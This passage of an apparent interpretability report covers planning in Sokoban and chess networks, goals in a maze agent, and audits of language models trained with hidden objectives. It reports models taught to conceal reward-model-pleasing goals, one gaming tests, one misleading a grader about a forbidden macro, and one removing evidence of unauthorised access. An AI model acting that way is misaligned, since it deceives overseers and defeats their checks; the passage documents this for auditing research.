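A description can also pass its tests and then fail on new kinds of input. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) studied this with small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. The strings had 20 kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep, and the network had to predict which kind of bracket closes next.

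The researchers simplified the second attention layer using common interpretability methods, then ran the simplified network. In one version, they kept only four dimensions of the vectors that determine the attention pattern. On strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, this version made almost exactly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified version often disagreed with it.

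Another simplification made each position attend only to its highest-scoring target, much as a RASP selector does. The simplified version matched the original closely except on strings nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified version did slightly better. Someone who extracted a bracket-matching program from the simplified version would overestimate the network's reliability. The racing program was misleading in the same way, because it finished on tracks where the network crashed.

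Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models that predict computer code. The models were trained on Java, and simplified versions of them were less faithful to the originals on other programming languages. The gaps seemed larger for predictions that depend on a precise rule, like matching brackets, than for those that draw on many local clues. This is a problem because people hope to find precise rules in a program.

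Interchange interventions don't remove this difficulty, because the researcher still has to choose the inputs. The best protection is to test on inputs unlike those used to build the description. Huang and colleagues tested their programs on inputs longer than those in training, but they also used inputs of those longer lengths to extract the programs.

### Comparing networks without naming the program

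If many descriptions fit one network, it may be easier to ask whether two networks work in the same way. Sun and Toneva call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Under this definition, a network can have many correct descriptions, as long as they are equivalent.

Nobody can list all the networks in such a set, so the researchers sample from it. For each of two networks, they make variants that should still use the same algorithm, for instance by changing parts that don't matter for the task. They then measure how well a linear map can translate one network's internal vectors into another's. If the two networks share an algorithm, a network should be closer to its own variant than to the other network only about half the time. If the algorithms differ, it should nearly always be closer to its own variant. When *p* is the share of comparisons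 in which a network is closer to its own variant, the score, called congruity, is

$$1 - |2p - 1|.$$

It is 1 when *p* is a half, 0.2 when *p* is 0.9 and 0 when *p* is 1.

The researchers first tested congruity on networks whose programs they knew. They wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two count duplicates. From each program, they made 100 networks with different weights and designs, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same program scored high. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs with one sorting program and one counting program averaged 0.01. Congruity distinguished programs that give the same answers and showed which were broadly similar.

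They then compared two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task of working out who receives a gift. Earlier studies had found that the two families use different circuits for this. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. It stayed high between Pythia models with 160 million and 2.8 billion parameters. If this holds more widely, researchers could extract a program from a small model and apply it to a larger one, at least for a single task.

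This answers part of the objection from Méloux's experiments, because a researcher can show that two networks share an algorithm without choosing between rival descriptions of it. In principle, someone could compile an extracted program into a network and check its congruity with the original. But to make variants of a real language model, a researcher has to know which parts don't matter, which requires having found the right circuit. The method also relies on linear similarity, so it may not work if networks don't store their variables linearly. A high score shows only that two networks work alike, so if neither has a known program, a researcher can't learn from the score what goal either one has.

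### What a claim about a goal would have to pass

Suppose an extracted program contains a variable called `target`, and someone claims that it is the network's goal. They would first have to say which part of the network holds the variable and give a map from that part to the variable's value. The map should be simple, preferably linear or fixed by the network's own weights, and it should work on cases that weren't used to find it. The same map should fail on a network with random weights.

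The swaps also have to show whether the location holds the robot's goal or its next move. On the earlier grid, a robot at f that is heading for c moves up, and a robot at i that is heading for g moves left. Suppose we copy what the location holds from the second robot into the first. If it holds the goal, the first robot should move down, which is the short way from f to g. If it holds the next move, the first robot would try to go left into the wall. The robot's behaviour changes in both cases, so a researcher who checked only for a change couldn't tell which one the location held.

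The same swap should redirect later moves as well as the first, and it should do so from other starting squares and on maps that are new to the network. Rival programs without a target, such as a table of moves, should fail some of these tests. If a rival passes them all, the evidence doesn't favour the program with a target over that rival.

Interchange interventions are also hard to use when the goal never changes, because they can only insert a value that the network produces on some input. If the target is c in every run, each swap replaces c with c and changes nothing. The researcher would have to write in a value for g directly, but a network that has only ever aimed for c may have no way to represent g as a target. They could train a second network to go to g and transplant the part that seems to hold its target, but separately trained networks often don't store the same thing in the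 same place. Swaps are therefore much better suited to goals a network takes from its instructions than to a fixed goal it acquired in training.

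## Have plans been found inside trained networks?

The most complete account of a plan inside a trained network is of a small recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Between 2019 and 2025, researchers progressed from observing how this kind of network behaves to tracing how its weights produce a plan. They studied the network directly, without translating it into RASP or any similar language.

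### A network that behaves like a planner

In Sokoban, the player walks around a grid and pushes a box by walking into it. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes, four targets and a playing area of 8 by 8 squares.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained networks on the game by model-free reinforcement learning, without giving them a model of the game or a procedure for trying out moves in advance. The most successful design was the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC).

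A DRC network's memory is laid out like the board. Each of its three layers holds 32 numbers for every square. The first numbers from all the squares form one map of the board, the second numbers form another, and so on. These maps are called channels, and the three layers have 96 in total. To update a square, the network mostly takes weighted sums of the numbers at that square and its eight neighbours, using 3-by-3 tables of weights called kernels. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, giving nine rounds of updates, and keeps its memory for the next move.

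The network solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty and did only 3.5% worse with seven boxes on the board. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, partly by whether a network does better with more time to compute. When they held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A planner should show this pattern, but a large set of heuristics that needs several rounds of computation to settle might show it too.

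### Reading the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan in the network's activations. They trained linear probes on the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square. One probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

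When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew during the first few moves, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, with several growing at once. In some levels, an obvious but blocked route appeared first, and a longer one then replaced it. The arrows also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

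To check that the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues edited the plan. They built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's learned vector for "never" on the squares of the short route, and its vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. They counted the edit as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Edits to the agent's own route succeeded 90 to 99% of the time, depending on the layer, and edits to a box's route 56 to 81%. Random vectors of similar size never averaged more than 34%.

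In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a similar network on hard levels from a standard collection instead of handmade levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box pushes 50 steps before they happened. Editing the predicted direction of a box changed what the agent did in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously ruining the level.

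They also studied why the agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. The circles seem to give the network time to complete its plan before it makes a push that it can't undo. The plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments elsewhere, and forcing the agent to wait six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. In versions of the game with a smaller penalty for doing nothing, newly trained networks did nothing in place of many of the circling steps.

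The two groups interpreted the planning process differently. Bush and colleagues thought it closely resembled a search in both directions. Taufeeque and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating them and choosing the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't do this, because they found no representation of how good each plan was. Probes could show the plan at each moment, but determining how the network produced it required looking at the weights.

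### Channels that mark future pushes

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. Many single channels already marked future moves in one direction. If a box has to go down twice and then right twice, a "down" channel is active at the first two squares of the route and a "right" channel at the next two. Some channels use negative values for this, and many shift the map by a square or two, which the researchers corrected for. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and sorted them into these groups:

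| Group | What the channels mark | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Squares from which the agent will push a box in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | Squares that the agent will leave in one direction | 10 |
| Combined paths | Future moves in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's next move | 8 |
| Objects | Mostly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No pattern that the researchers could identify | 21 |

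The first three groups contain 59 channels, which the researchers call path channels. The other three contain 37. Some path channels cover roughly the next 10 steps, while others cover pushes about 10 to 50 steps away. This division lets the network plan for two boxes that must cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel stores the later push until the agent has made the earlier one, and then a short-term channel takes over the later push.

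To test the grouping, the researchers cleared the memory of some channels at every step, so the network had to recompute their values from the current board. Clearing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Clearing a random 37 of the path channels still caused a drop of 41.3%, so their greater number doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers also edited the channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take:

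| What they edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Next-action channels, one value shared across the board | 99.7% |
| Next-action channels, at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels together | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box movement, using the 2024 probe | 82.5% |
| Agent movement, using the 2024 probe | 20.7% |

The next-action channels scored highest, but they are the least informative about planning because they sit just before the output and contain only the next move. The 86.3% for box movement is better evidence of a plan. The agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the scores also included moments when it was.

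These channels meet the working definition of a plan because they represent pushes the agent hasn't made yet, and changing them changes what the agent does now. They also store the route, unlike the unrolled RASP program for the robot, which stored only distances.

### The algorithm in ten or so lines

Because each channel has a meaning, the kernels that connect channels are readable too. A kernel from a "right" channel to itself can take an active square and activate the next square to the right, which extends the path by one push. The following pseudocode is this report's own summary of what Taufeeque and colleagues describe. Nobody extracted it from the weights automatically, and it leaves out the long-term channels. Here `path[d][s]` is high when the plan is to push a box in direction *d* from square *s*:

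```
 1. at the start of a level, set path[d][s] = 0 everywhere
 2. nine times before each move, for every d and s:
 3.     score = path[d][s]
 4.     if a box is on s, or a target is next to s in direction d:
            raise score
 5.     add path[d] from the squares just before and just after s
 6.     add a smaller share of other directions, where a route could turn
 7.     if s is a wall, a target or just behind a box: lower score
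 8.     subtract the paths in other directions at s
 9.     path[d][s] = score, kept within fixed limits
10. mark where the agent must stand for each push, and how to get there
11. move in the direction marked at the agent's own square
```

Suppose a box stands on square 1 of a corridor and its target is square 5, four squares to the right. In the finished plan, the "right" path is high on squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. In the first round, line 4 marks square 1, because the box is there, and square 4, because the target is next to it. In the second round, line 5 extends the path forwards to square 2 and backwards to square 3, which completes it. Extending the path from only one end would have taken four rounds. Line 7 keeps the path from extending past the target or behind the box.

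The weights for going straight on are larger than those for turning, so a path turns mainly when it can't go straight. This can lead it into a dead end. In one large level that the researchers built, the path growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, turned at a wall and then hit another wall. The value there became strongly negative. Line 5 adds negative values as well as positive ones, so the kernels that build paths can also erase them. Here they spread the negative value back along the path, weakening it as far as the junction. A path could then grow along the other branch, and it eventually met the one coming from the box.

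To check this explanation, the researchers forced the value at the wall to be positive. The path no longer collapsed, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated the test on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had suddenly faded next to a negative value. Making that value positive prevented the fading 85% of the time in long-term channels but only 49% in short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels have other uses, including the competition in line 8.

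That competition determines which route a box takes. In a level with two equally good routes, one going down first and the other right first, both appeared at the start, and the slightly stronger one suppressed the other within a few steps. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active. The long-term channels aren't part of this competition, so the network can hold a plan for a later push alongside a conflicting plan for an earlier push.

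This partly answers the earlier question about search. The network does develop competing routes and keep one of them, and Taufeeque and colleagues now compare the path values to a score for each possible action. But the values don't measure how long a route is. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two unfinished paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer path. When the longer path lacked three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network normally picks a short route because the route's two halves meet sooner, not because it compares lengths. A program with the line `choose the shortest route` would therefore match most of the network's behaviour but describe the mechanism incorrectly.

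### How far the explanation goes

The researchers used their knowledge of the mechanism to fix a failure. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, including the outer walls, and on much larger levels its paths faded after 10 to 15 squares. The researchers multiplied the kernels that maintain and update the memory by a constant, so that the paths would lose less strength at each step. They also had to replace the network's last stage, which accepts only one board size, with a small probe that reads the next move. The modified network solved a 40-by-40 level that the original could not. The paper's main text gives the constant as 1.4, but according to the more detailed account in the appendix, 1.2 solved the level and 1.4 trapped the plan in a loop.

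Four other networks that started from different random weights had similar channels and kernels. These were identified with an automatic labelling method, not by inspecting every channel. The competition between directions was clear in most of these networks but less so in the rest. So training this design on Sokoban seems to produce the algorithm reliably, though a transformer trained on the same game might learn something different.

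The account is still incomplete. The researchers left 21 channels unlabelled and can't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the agent by one square sometimes changes which plan it chooses, for no apparent reason. The neat pattern of the path-extending kernels is an average, and most of the individual kernels they display don't have it. They also didn't run a program like the one above in the network's place and count how often the two agree, so there is no match accuracy to compare with D-RASP's. Their evidence is that most of their edits to particular parts of the network had the predicted effect.

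### Looking ahead in chess

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that people use to play chess. It has 109 million parameters, compared with 1.29 million in the Sokoban network. It is part of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine that combines the network with an external search through possible moves. The paper examines the network without this search. The network alone still plays at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, using a single pass through its 15 layers to choose each move.

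The network is a transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine what information it holds at a particular square. Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved but a weaker version didn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and a white rook gives checkmate on h4. A player who looks ahead would choose the knight move because it lets the rook give checkmate two moves later (counting each side's moves separately). If the network does this, it should hold important information at h4 before the knight moves.

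To test this, the researchers changed one small detail of each position, such as adding a piece, so that the best move changed. They then copied the internal state of one square from the altered position into a run on the original. Copying the layer 10 state of the third move's destination square, h4 in the example, would typically lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the first move's destination and the altered square, the most important other square had a much smaller effect, equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

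One attention head seems to move this information to where the network uses it. The head often attends from the destination of the first move to the destination of the third. Setting that single attention value to zero did more damage than zeroing the head's other 4,095 values. In over a tenth of the puzzles, the damage was enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18% or less. Other heads follow the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook, and the network seems to use them to work out what a piece could do after a future move. In RASP, a knight head would be a `select` whose condition is "one knight's move away". A simple probe also predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

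This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but the Sokoban work gives stronger evidence of a planning algorithm. The researchers didn't show how the network finds the line of play or whether it compares that line with others. They also chose puzzles on which looking ahead was especially likely. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

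In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) traced Leela's computation by training sparse substitutes for its MLPs and attention layers. They found tactical considerations that they could check against the board position, and signs that the network processes several lines of reasoning in parallel.

A network can also look ahead correctly and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied Leela's final output step to its intermediate layers to find the move the network would have made at each stage. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output was wrong. In these puzzles, the look-ahead still seemed to be working normally, because the third move's destination was still unusually important and probes could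 still read the future moves.

Most of these winning moves were sacrifices, and the network usually replaced them with a quiet move. In 63% of the puzzles, the right move still ranked first after the last attention layer, so the final MLP must have demoted it. The later layers also gave more weight to safe play. When the researchers steered the network away from safety, it chose the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles. A program that described only the look-ahead would mispredict the network's move in all 8,648 puzzles, even though it correctly described part of the network. To predict what a system will do, a reader therefore has to find both its plan and whatever can override that plan.

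### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes considers possible rhymes before it writes a line of poetry, rather than only when it reaches the end. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model represented "rabbit" and "habit" as candidates before it had written any of the second line. It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". When they inserted an unrelated word, the model wrote a line that led up to that word. The candidate meets the working definition of a plan because it stands for a future word and changes the words that come before it.

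The researchers found this with attribution graphs. To make one, they replace the model's MLPs with a trained substitute made of sparse features, most of which have a recognisable meaning, such as a particular word. They run it on one prompt and hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from that run. Each feature's input is then a sum of contributions from earlier features. They draw these contributions as arrows, remove the weak ones, and test the remaining explanation by changing features in the real model.

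An attribution graph is more like a record of one run than a program. Take this two-line program:

```
if x > 3:  y = 2 * x
else:      y = x + 1
```

For *x* = 5, a record of the run would show that *y* is 10 because the program doubled 5. This is correct, but it omits the condition and the second line, so a reader couldn't use it to predict the result for *x* = 2. Similarly, a graph with fixed attention can show that information moved from one word to another in this prompt, but it omits the rule that determined where the model attended, which in RASP is the `select` line. Taufeeque and colleagues similarly note that Anthropic's explanations hold only for the prompts they explain, whereas an analysis of weights applies to every input.

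Researchers have since tried to find out when language models plan and when they improvise, choosing each word as they reach it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that earlier studies assumed a fixed distance between the present word and the planned one, needed a new probe for each task, or covered only narrow domains. It proposes a general procedure for distinguishing planning from improvisation and applies it to cases including the Anthropic poem. It also compares a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The base model already planned but carried out its plans less effectively, so instruction tuning seems to refine planning that is already there.

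*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that hidden planning appears as models grow. If so, the absence of a plan in a small model would be poor evidence about a large one. Researchers have extracted whole programs only from small models.

Where the information is stored also affects whether it counts as a plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes representations that a probe can detect from places where copying in a different state changes the output. It cites a finding from the same year that most open models of up to 30 billion parameters keep the information at the last word token and don't move it to a later position. In a poem, that would be the word the next line has to rhyme with. A model could then improvise the rhyme by looking back at that word when it reaches the end of the new line and picking one that sounds right, which would need little more than a `select`.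 If the model has already chosen a word and is building the line around it, changing the choice should also change the middle of the line. A test that checks only the final rhyme therefore can't distinguish planning from improvisation.

### Representations first, algorithms second

In all these cases, people found where a network represents its future actions before working out how it produces or uses them. Taufeeque and colleagues could interpret the Sokoban kernels because they already knew which channel represented which push. Thurnherr proposes the opposite order, starting with a complete low-level program and working up to its plans. Nobody used a RASP-style extraction to find any of the plans described here, and the Sokoban pseudocode came at the end of the work.

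The games also made the representations unusually easy to find. Both game networks have a separate place for every square, and the researchers could check a suspected plan against the agent's later moves or the puzzle's known solution. A planned rhyme can be checked in a similar way, because the word eventually appears in the text. A plan to mislead a user over many conversations would not correspond to a square and might never correspond to a single word, so researchers would have much less to guide them to the right variables, whether they started from the activations or from a decompiled program.

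## Have goals been found inside trained networks, and did it take a program?

People already knew the goals behind the plans in the previous section, such as pushing boxes onto targets or finishing a rhyme. Finding a goal is harder when training doesn't determine the goal, or when a model has learned to hide it. Researchers have made progress on both problems without extracting a program.

### A goal that training left ambiguous

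Lauro Langosco and his colleagues trained a network to walk through mazes, rewarding it whenever it reached a piece of cheese. In all 100,000 training mazes, the cheese was in the 5-by-5 block of squares in the top right corner. An agent that headed for the cheese would have behaved almost identically to one that headed for the corner, so the reward couldn't determine which of the two the network learned.

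In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested a trained network after moving the cheese. They used about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. In others it went to the corner instead, and occasionally it went to neither.

A simple statistical model predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese. It used the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the path length from the cheese to the decision square. The straight-line distance to the decision square mattered even after the researchers accounted for path length. This would be surprising if the agent only compared routes, because cheese just behind a wall can be a long walk away. Mini and colleagues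 conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it.

Nobody has extracted a program from this network. Their findings suggest that one would look less like `target = find(cheese)` and more like this:

```
cheese_pull = stronger when the cheese is close, even through a wall
corner_pull = attraction towards the top right corner
move        = a step in the direction of the stronger pull
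```

The exact rule for comparing the two pulls is still unknown, and the statistical model is wrong about more than one maze in six.

### Moving the cheese inside the network

The network has 3.5 million parameters. About halfway through, it holds 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 map of the maze. Mini and colleagues inspected them by eye and found that 11 tracked the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the values in these channels with values from a run on another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. A new cheese position often calls for the same move, so the 40% isn't a success rate. The 11% suggests that the channels also carry a little information about something else.

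The researchers then raised just one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, and this often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. The edit worked less well for squares far from the route to the top right corner, and the agent sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored real cheese.

They scored each edit by the typical probability of a correct step along the direct path to the chosen square. On 13-by-13 mazes, this score averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. At 0.695 per step, the agent would walk a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 3% of the time, though it might still arrive after detours. Moving the real cheese worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found.

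They also subtracted the network's activations in a maze without cheese from its activations in the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this "cheese vector" from the activations made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the corner worked only when they added it. If the network stored the strength of each goal as a single adjustable number, both vectors should have worked in both directions.

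Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". That description doesn't fit well with John Wentworth's proposal, in which engineers find one target and replace it. Editing eleven channels leaves in place the network's other ways of tracking the cheese and its attraction to the corner.

It's also debatable whether the edits changed a goal at all. Suppose someone overwrites the result of `find(charger)` in the robot's program, so that the robot goes to the wrong square. The robot is still looking for its charger but has false information about where it is. The cheese edits seem to work the same way. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese from the network. The researchers found information that the goal depends on. Whatever makes the network approach cheese, rather than avoid it, is probably in the weights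 that turn this information into moves.

### An objective hidden in a language model

A language model's goals are not locations on a map, so researchers have built models with known hidden goals to test whether others can find them. Anthropic did this in 2025 with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model was trained. The training text included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as favoring recipes with chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever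 it predicted reward models would score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it. Two of the methods used in the 2025 work take the model out of its usual role. One makes it write the user's next message, and the other makes it continue plain text. A model that has learned to withhold information as an assistant may still reveal it in these other roles.

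A human team can't play the game again once it knows the answer, so Anthropic researchers replaced the teams with AI agents. These agents succeeded when they had a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the autoencoder's data didn't include the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. They suggest the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the data for incriminating documents. Such a search would be little help to an outside auditor who has the model but not its training data.

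### Descriptions in English

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried another tool on the same model, a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation vector $h$ and writes a short text $z$ about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to produce the original vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two vectors:

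$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where AR is the reconstructor. Nobody knows exactly what an activation encodes, so nobody can mark the text right or wrong directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that training instead treats a text as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. The finished autoencoders removed 60 to 80% of the error that would come from always guessing the average vector.

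This training doesn't require the text to be readable. Without a first stage of training on ordinary summaries, some runs produced garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. When training included that stage, paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so the researchers saw little sign that the two models were using a private code.

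An auditing agent with this tool could find the hidden objective without access to the training data, even though the autoencoder was trained only on general text. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of this as a known reward-model bias. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same text didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

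There are three reasons for caution. The verbalizer started as a copy of the model being studied, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. The descriptions from a natural language autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but didn't connect them to reward models. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, searching alone worked well, and adding the descriptions didn't improve the results.

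An agent could also succeed without finding the model's goal. It only had to show that the model knew its odd habits matched documented biases of reward models. The model could know this and still have those habits for some other reason.

An experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to finding a goal. The researchers asked the model for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions showed a reward for even numbers. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, though descriptions of its activations did mention it. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector. So its choice depended on which answer it represented as earning a reward. Kenton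 defines an agent as a system that adapts when its actions have different effects, and by that definition this is some evidence that the model was aiming for the reward. But the experiment used a single artificial prompt, and the researchers call the model's behaviour on it brittle.

Descriptions have also suggested intentions in more realistic cases. In one training run, Claude Mythos Preview was supposed to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, the variable was meant to mislead a grader. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) mentions another case, in which an early version of the same model gained access it wasn't supposed to have and removed the evidence. The descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

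A safety team would want to read intentions like these, but the descriptions often contain false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text in front of the model, because they had no correct answers to compare with claims about its aims.

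### Fifty-six hidden behaviours

One model with one objective is a small test. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 models by combining 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching them and two ways of training the models not to confess. Some of the behaviours resemble goals, such as promoting Russia's geopolitical interests or making users emotionally attached. Others, such as becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation, are closer to habits. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the model's behaviour per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

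| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Finishing an answer that someone else began, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. Tools that do use them helped with some of the easier models, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

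Part of the problem was how the agent used the evidence. One model wrote code that gave the expected answers to tests without solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles instead of testing for this behavior. A better investigator might get more from the same tools. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that narrow training of this kind can leave unusually clear traces, so a goal that emerged gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find.

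Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, were among the most useful tools for looking inside the models. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) tested them on models that give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. However, its guesses are often wrong, and it gives no indication of which answers are uncertain.

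*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may also work out the original text from the activations and answer from that. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this with models that had learned facts about fictional people. The prompt contained only a person's name, so the answer wasn't in the text. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, up from about 5% without the special training. So they recovered some information beyond the text, but not much.

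### How the forms of answer compare

These methods give answers in four forms, which the table compares with a program:

| Form | Precision | Can people run and test it? | Cost for a large model | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction in activation space | Exact numbers with a loose meaning | They can add or subtract it, but not run it by itself | Low | When the network uses it |
| Labelled feature | Often a broad label | They can predict when it is active, or change it | High to set up, then low | Concepts rare in its training data |
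| Sentence | Specific, but often wrong in the details | They can edit it and turn it back into a vector | High for long texts | Causes and conditions |
| Classifier's verdict | A definite answer to one question | They can test it on known cases | Low once trained | Reasons, and anything nobody asked |
| Program | Exact, if the variables have clear meanings | They can run it on new inputs and swap its variables | Unknown, since nobody has extracted a whole one | Whatever the simplification removed |

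Finding a direction can take very little compute. The cheese vector took two runs of the network, one with cheese and one without. But the researchers had to suspect that cheese mattered to make this comparison, and the vector doesn't show when the agent will choose the corner instead.

To label a feature, a person or a language model looks at the texts where the feature is most active and names what they have in common. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label that performs well may fail when the data change. A second language model can test a label by using it to predict the feature's activity, but Feldhus and Kopf note that a high score may reflect that model's skill at spotting patterns rather than the quality of the label. They add that describing whole circuits automatically remains an open problem. If a goal consists of many features working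 together, researchers might therefore be able to label every feature without being able to describe the goal.

Sentences are the easiest form to read, but describing every token takes a lot of text. At up to 500 tokens per description, a transcript of 100,000 tokens could need 50 million tokens of descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this by averaging the activations over as many as 256 positions before describing them. At 256 positions, the same transcript would need about 390 descriptions. Averaging made a secret word harder to find, because the signs of it were concentrated at the start of the model's reply. It made invented facts easier to find until the averaged span became longer than the invented passage.

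More training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more useful to an auditor, who needs different information from the reconstructor. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, the reconstructions kept improving, but after the first 100 rounds the descriptions became less informative about the model's mathematical reasoning.

A classifier detects only what it was trained to detect. Langosco's meta-model, for example, flagged backdoors but didn't show what they did. The result also depends on which data the classifier is given. To judge whether Claude suspected that it was in a test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues classified descriptions from 50 random tokens per transcript. In a scenario about blackmail, this method flagged fewer transcripts than reading what Claude had written, because the sample usually missed the short passage where Claude mentioned its suspicion.

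### Measuring goals or naming them directly

Thurnherr thought sentences were too ambiguous to describe goals. He suggested a "goal space" in which each goal would be a vector, so people could measure how far a system's goal is from the one they want. He did not know what the axes should be or whether such a space is possible.

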